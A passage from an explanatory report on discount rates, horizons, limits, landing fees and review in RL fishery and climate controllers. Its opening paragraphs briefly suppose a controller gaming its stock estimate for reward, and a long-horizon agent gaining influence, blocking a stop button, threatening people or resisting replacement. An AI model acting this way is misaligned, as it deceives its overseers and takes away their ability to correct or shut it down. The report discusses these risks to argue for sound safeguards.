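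A narrow controller that keeps learning after deployment could still learn to manipulate its data. Trawlers' catch rates stayed high while the northern cod declined. If the controller's reward depends on a stock estimate based on such catch rates, it might find a sequence of quotas that keeps the estimate high while the real stock shrinks. Shortening its horizon might prevent this, but would also remove its reason to conserve. An independent survey that the quotas can't distort is a better solution.

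The risk is more serious for a general agent that can affect people, money or records, can predict how people will respond, and is rewarded for results over many years. A benevolent goal doesn't remove its incentive to gain influence. An agent that maximises the fish stock over a century would benefit from stopping a future minister who wants to raise the quota or replace the agent. Holtman describes a similar problem with stop buttons. An agent whose goal has nothing to do with the button may still benefit from threatening people to get their help and blocking the button first.

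A language model that recommends one quota and then stops is much closer to the narrow controller, even if it considers the next hundred years. The case for myopia is stronger if the ministry gives the model a budget, permanent access to the landing records, and a reward based on catches decades from now.

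## How can an agent with a short horizon be made to look after the long run?

A controller that plans one year ahead and places no value on the remaining stock will catch everything it profitably can. In Rawat's comparison of learning methods on a simulated fishery, an agent that maximised each period's profit and ignored the stock emptied the fishery in about fifteen steps. Designers may still want a short horizon, because longer ones make training harder and can make a powerful agent more dangerous. If they use one, they have to bring in long-run considerations from outside the agent.

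| Design | Who makes the long-run judgment | What goes wrong most easily |
|---|---|---|
| A price on the stock left over | Whoever calculates the price | With a slow stock, a tiny error in the price has a huge effect |
| A minimum stock | Whoever sets the minimum | The stock estimate is too high, or the minimum no longer suits the resource |
| Periodic approval | The reviewers | They are misinformed or impatient, or compare each plan only with last year's |

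### A price on the fish left behind

Water values do this job for reservoirs. In a fishery, suppose that a landed tonne sells for 1 and that the designer credits the agent with λ (lambda) for each tonne alive at the start of next year. If x is the stock before fishing and s the escapement, a one-year agent maximises

(x − s) + γλ(s + F(s))

and therefore leaves fish until 1 = γλ(1 + F′(s)). With λ = 1 this is the marginal-growth rule, so an agent that looks one year ahead leaves exactly as many fish as an owner who plans for ever.

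But the price has to be very accurate. The figures below are this report's own calculations for the slow and fast stocks in the earlier examples, assuming a 3% discount rate and no harvest costs.

| Price λ | Slow stock (r = 0.05): escapement | Fast stock (r = 0.5): escapement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 46 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 47 |
| 1.03 | 50 | 50 |

Setting the price 2% too low has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 3% to 5.1%. That is just above the slow stock's growth rate, so the agent liquidates the stock, consistent with what *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026) calls "Clark's rule". If the price is more than about 8% too high, the agent never fishes the slow stock. The agent neither liquidates the fast stock nor leaves it unfished as long as the price is between 0.69 and 2.06.

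The slow stock is so sensitive because its marginal growth varies only from 5% when the sea is nearly empty to −5% when it is full, so a small change in the price moves the best escapement a long way. Nobody can value a living fish to within 2%, and changes in the market price make the problem worse. If the price of landed fish rose by 2% for one season and the designer did not adjust λ, the agent would sell the whole slow stock. Harvest costs that rise as fish become scarce would reduce this sensitivity.

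Designers can also let the agent learn how much to value the state it leaves at the end of its horizon. Rawat describes TD-MPC2, a receding-horizon method that learns this terminal value and worked with one set of settings across 104 simulated control tasks, most of them with robots. But the algorithm learns the value using a discount factor, gamma, so the weight given to the long run still depends on the setting that the short horizon was meant to replace.

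### A limit the agent can't cross

The designer can instead give the one-year agent no price and forbid it to leave fewer than 20 tonnes. The agent then catches everything above 20 tonnes, just as it did with a price of 1.00. If the designer sets this limit 2% too low, the slow stock ends up 0.4 tonnes smaller, whereas the same error in the price would make it disappear. This makes a limit especially attractive for slow stocks.

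A limit also need not reduce the catch much. In the July 2025 version of the walleye study by Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, the gaps between policies are much smaller than in the scores quoted earlier. The best rule that banned fishing at low stocks had an average total catch of 253, compared with about 250 for the two RL agents and 237 for a constant fishing rate. RL's lead in trophy fishing also shrinks, from about 100% to about 30%. All the policies relied on survey estimates with random errors of around 10%.

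A limit protects the long run only if the optimiser can't change it. When the researchers in the same study tuned the rule for trophy fishing, its lower threshold fell to zero, so the rule no longer banned fishing, however small the stock was.

Larger errors in the stock estimate can make a limit useless. Suppose 20.8 tonnes are in the water and the estimate is twice the true figure, as it was for the northern cod. The controller subtracts the minimum of 20 tonnes from the estimated 41.6 and allows a catch of 21.6, which is more than the whole stock. An agent with a perfect price would make the same mistake, because it also works out its quota from the estimate.

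Charging fishers a fee for each tonne they land can avoid this problem. In 2002 Martin Weitzman showed that a fee can work better than a quota when fishers know more about the stock than the regulator does. In the earlier example, catching a tonne costs 20/x at a stock of x. With a fee of 0.46 a tonne, fishing stops being profitable once the stock falls to 37 tonnes, however wrong the regulator's estimate is.

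*Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas* (Hannesson and Kennedy, 2005) compared the two methods in simulations of a stock with random growth. Fees did better when stock estimates were imprecise, but quotas could do better when the price or availability of fish was uncertain. In the example, a 10% rise in the price of fish would lower the stopping point from 37 tonnes to 31. A fee would also do little to protect fish that gather in dense schools, since they stay cheap to catch even when few are left.

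A fixed limit can also become outdated. If warming water reduced the habitat's capacity to 40 tonnes of fish, a minimum stock of 50 tonnes would close the fishery permanently. An agent given a price instead of a limit would move to a new target, provided that someone updated its growth curve. Similarly, a minimum storage level in a reservoir is no help in a drought if operators can never draw below it. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, but operators under pressure will be tempted to use the exception when there is no emergency.

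### Approval by someone with a longer view

Reviewers can veto an agent's decisions or score them in advance, as in MONA. They can consider things missing from the simulator, such as a new disease or a town that depends on one species.

The cod fishery effectively had this arrangement, with scientists advising and a minister approving. It failed first because the stock estimate was wrong, and then because the minister postponed most of the cut that the original target required. A reviewer who faces an election or the closure of a fish plant may have a shorter horizon than the agent's designer.

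Reviewers can also approve a collapse in small steps. Suppose a department rejects any plan that would reduce the slow stock by more than 5% in a year, and the stock starts at 50 tonnes. The agent proposes a 5% reduction every year. Its first catch is 3.75 tonnes, three times what the stock can sustain, and after 18 approvals fewer than 20 tonnes are left. The department could prevent this by comparing each plan with a fixed stock level instead of last year's stock, which amounts to adding a limit.

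A language model could take over some of the reviewing, but the department would have to give it a discount rate. If the rates in *EconEvals* applied to fish as well as money, most of the models tested there would approve liquidating the slow stock. How often to review depends on the resource. Yearly approval suits a fishing quota, but nobody can usefully check every hourly release from a dam, so reviewers should instead approve the water values or the operating rule.

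### Policies that are optimal but neither sustainable nor safe

Good management can mean maximizing discounted reward, maintaining a minimum standard of living, or keeping environmental risk below a limit. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) asked whether a policy that meets one of these standards also meets the others.

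In their very simple model of collapse, the environment is either prosperous or degraded. An agent can use a prosperous environment lightly for a guaranteed reward, or heavily for a reward that is usually larger. Heavy use carries a yearly chance p of collapse. A degraded environment yields nothing, and it can recover only under light use, with a yearly chance q.

The researchers compared two policies. The cautious one always uses the environment lightly. The risky one uses it heavily until it collapses, then lightly until it recovers. They judged both by three standards:

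- A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher discounted value.
- It is *sustainable* if every state the agent eventually visits has a discounted value above a chosen minimum, which represents people's needs.
- It is *safe* if the agent eventually stays in the prosperous state. This "safe operating space" allows no risk of collapse at all.

They found that meeting one standard (optimality, sustainability or safety) doesn't guarantee meeting either of the others, and that all eight combinations can occur. The cautious policy is always safe, but it isn't sustainable if light use yields less than people need. The risky policy is never safe, but it can be optimal, and sometimes sustainable too.

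A higher discount factor γ favours caution, because the agent gives more weight to the barren years after a collapse. But conflicts between the standards remain even at γ = 1. If heavy use yields twice as much as light use and the yearly chance of recovery is 20%, an agent that doesn't discount should still choose heavy use when the chance of collapse is below about 14%, because the extra yield in good years more than makes up for the years lost to collapse.

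Raising the discount factor γ can also make the risky policy count as sustainable without changing its results. With the same rewards and recovery and a 10% chance of collapse, a degraded environment is worth 14% of the high reward at γ = 0.5 and 58% at γ = 0.99. If people need 30% of the high reward, the policy passes only at the higher γ, though they earn nothing during a collapse at either value. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles "weak" sustainability, in which future gains can make up for environmental losses. This definition would be of little use to a community that can't borrow against the recovery.

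The researchers' formulas also give the discount rate at which the best policy changes. If R is the light reward divided by the heavy one, caution is optimal when

δ < Rp / (1 − R − p) − q

as long as p is less than 1 − R. The last column below applies this to their rough timescales for three real systems, with R = 0.5. It is the author's own calculation.

| System | Typical time to collapse under heavy use | Typical time to recover | Caution is optimal below a yearly discount rate of |
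|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, fast collapse | 20 years | Practically never | 5.3% |
| Climate, slow collapse | 50 years | Practically never | 2.0% |
| Fishery | 20 years | 50 years | 3.3% |
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | 0.7% |

Farmland fares worst because its collapse is so far away. Barfuss and colleagues used discount factors of 0.95 to 0.99, or yearly rates of about 1% to 5%, and concluded that the optimal way to farm is very likely to be neither sustainable nor safe. They put the climate near the boundary. They could reach no clear answer for fisheries because the critical rate given by the formula rises from 0.2% to 11% as R goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the range they considered. With R = 0.5, Britain's move from 3.5% to 3% would change the recommended policy for a fishery.

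The paper describes these applications as qualitative, and a real fishery has more than two states. When the paper tested all parameter values between 0 and 1, the three standards agreed in about 45% of cases, and the most common disagreement was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. That percentage is a poor guide to how often the standards would agree for real resources, because their parameters aren't spread evenly across that range.

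One suggested remedy is to choose the policy with the highest welfare among those that are both safe and sustainable. In a fishery, this means combining a minimum stock with a price on the fish left in the water. Suppose a price of 1.00 on the slow stock is meant to make the agent leave 20 tonnes, and the minimum is 15. If the price falls to 0.98, the agent still leaves 15 tonnes, whereas it would leave none without the minimum.

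### Training an agent to stay within boundaries

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) trained agents without any measure of welfare, using two simplified models of the world economy and climate. In the smaller one, the agent can support renewable energy through taxes or subsidies, slow economic growth, do both or do neither. It has to keep the excess carbon in the atmosphere below 345 billion tonnes and world output above $40 trillion a year. Crossing either boundary ends the episode.

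The agent found routes that an earlier study had judged impossible, but where it ended up depended on the reward. When the reward grew with distance from the boundaries, a fully trained agent always reached an economy based on renewable energy that needed no further management. When the reward was 1 for every step inside the boundaries, it sometimes settled close to the edge, in an economy that still ran on fossil fuels and needed permanent management. A quota agent that always allows fishing down to the minimum escapement similarly has no margin for a bad year.

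In the larger model, episodes lasted up to 500 years. Partway through training, the agent often did nothing between years 20 and 60 and crossed the carbon boundary after year 100. It needed many more episodes to learn to act early. With still more training, its success declined, possibly because its memory had filled with later years and held too few of the early ones that mattered. Random errors in its observations could also severely reduce its success.

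The discount factor was 0.96 in both models. If each step is a year, everything after year 100 is less than 2% of the total value. An agent that earns 1 a year would therefore not give up 0.5 today to prevent a crossing in year 100, even if the crossing would end all later rewards. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, a 2023 follow-up, makes this trade-off possible in the smaller model by adding a penalty for policies to the reward.

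A limit that exists only in the reward is a penalty, and discounting shrinks it the further in the future it falls. A firm limit has to restrict the agent's decisions directly. In a quota controller, this can be a single line of code, outside the learned policy, that lowers any quota that would take the estimated stock below the minimum.

### Who should choose the settings?

Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* that the people who set up an RL problem gain power over the resource, even if officials keep the final say. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the fishery agent that was later tried on Argentine hake.

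They distinguish three kinds of power. Someone who writes the reward can favour one group's interests over another's. Someone who decides which rewards and simulators are possible sets the agenda. Someone who defines the states, the actions and the transition rule has the deepest power, because other people may come to accept those definitions as how the world is. A designer who models only one fish species leaves out its predators, and one who lets the agent set only quotas rules out closing part of the sea.

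Choosing the discount factor, γ, is a policy decision, as is choosing the states, actions and rewards. A small change in γ can determine whether the slow stock survives, but few fishers or ministers would recognise it as a matter of policy. If a private company supplies the software, they may not even be able to see the choice.

Chapman and colleagues also ask who is responsible if a stock collapses under an agent's rules. To win a negligence case, the injured party would have to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. The developer could reply that the agent learned the policy by interacting with its environment and that nobody could have predicted it. This defence is weak when the discount rate caused the collapse. The developer can compare that rate with the stock's growth rate before training starts, and a simulation would show the collapse before the agent set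 any real quotas.

Recommendations for these agents include involving the communities that depend on the resource, using open code and data, documenting how developers tune and train the agents, having outsiders audit them, and settling legal responsibility in advance. Community involvement has a limit, since people who will fish in 2080 can't take part now. Fishers with loans to repay may also prefer a higher discount rate than the public does.

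It seems best to assign each setting to people who can be held accountable for it. Elected officials should choose the yearly discount rate and the lowest stock they will accept, and publish both. Scientists who don't work for the fleet or the software company should supply the growth rate and the stock estimate. The developer should then convert the yearly rate into a discount factor (gamma) for the chosen time step, set the terminal value, and show that the trained agent behaves as the officials intended.

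### A test before the agent sets real quotas

Fisheries scientists already have a suitable framework in management strategy evaluation. Analysts choose several harvest rules, simulate each one and score the results against explicit goals, which fishers and other interested groups usually help to define. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out that this can compare only the rules that someone thought of including. RL can suggest new ones, and the same simulations can then test the settings behind them:

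1. **Discount rate.** Retrain the agent at several yearly rates, such as 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and find out where the stock starts to collapse.
2. **Step length.** Retrain with monthly or weekly steps, converting gamma so that the yearly rate stays the same. The long-run stock should hardly change. If it does, either the conversion is wrong or the agent can't learn well at the higher gamma.
3. **Horizon.** Double the episode length, and check whether the software treats the last step as a true ending. A jump in catches near the end is a sign of a missing terminal value.
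4. **Growth rate.** Train the agent on one growth rate and run it on lower ones.
5. **Stock.** Start some runs from a depleted stock and others from a full one, and give the agent estimates that are too high.

Each version needs several training runs, because reinforcement learning can produce different policies from the same settings. Simulations of a slow-moving stock should cover at least a century.

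The final stock is the most important column in the results. The table below, also the author's own calculation, shows the results these tests would give for the slow stock if every agent solved its training problem perfectly. The stock starts at 100 tonnes and harvesting costs nothing. The value of all catches is calculated at a 3% discount rate, whatever rate the agent trained with.

| Training setup | Value of all catches | Stock left in the long run (tonnes) |
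|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, yearly steps, no end date | 106.7 | 20 |
| Same, but at 1% a year | 100.0 | 40 |
| Same, but at 5% a year | 100.0 | 0 |
| Monthly steps with the common default γ = 0.99 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 3% a year, but ending after 20 years with no terminal value | 102.9 | 0 |
| 3% a year, but with growth underestimated at 4% | 105.7 | 12.5 |

The agents trained at 1% and 5% have the same score, but one leaves 40 tonnes of fish and the other leaves none. The best score is less than 7% above the worst, and a developer could easily attribute that gap to imperfect training. The fisheries department should therefore set the lowest acceptable stock before it sees any results, and reject any agent that leaves less than that, however high its reward.
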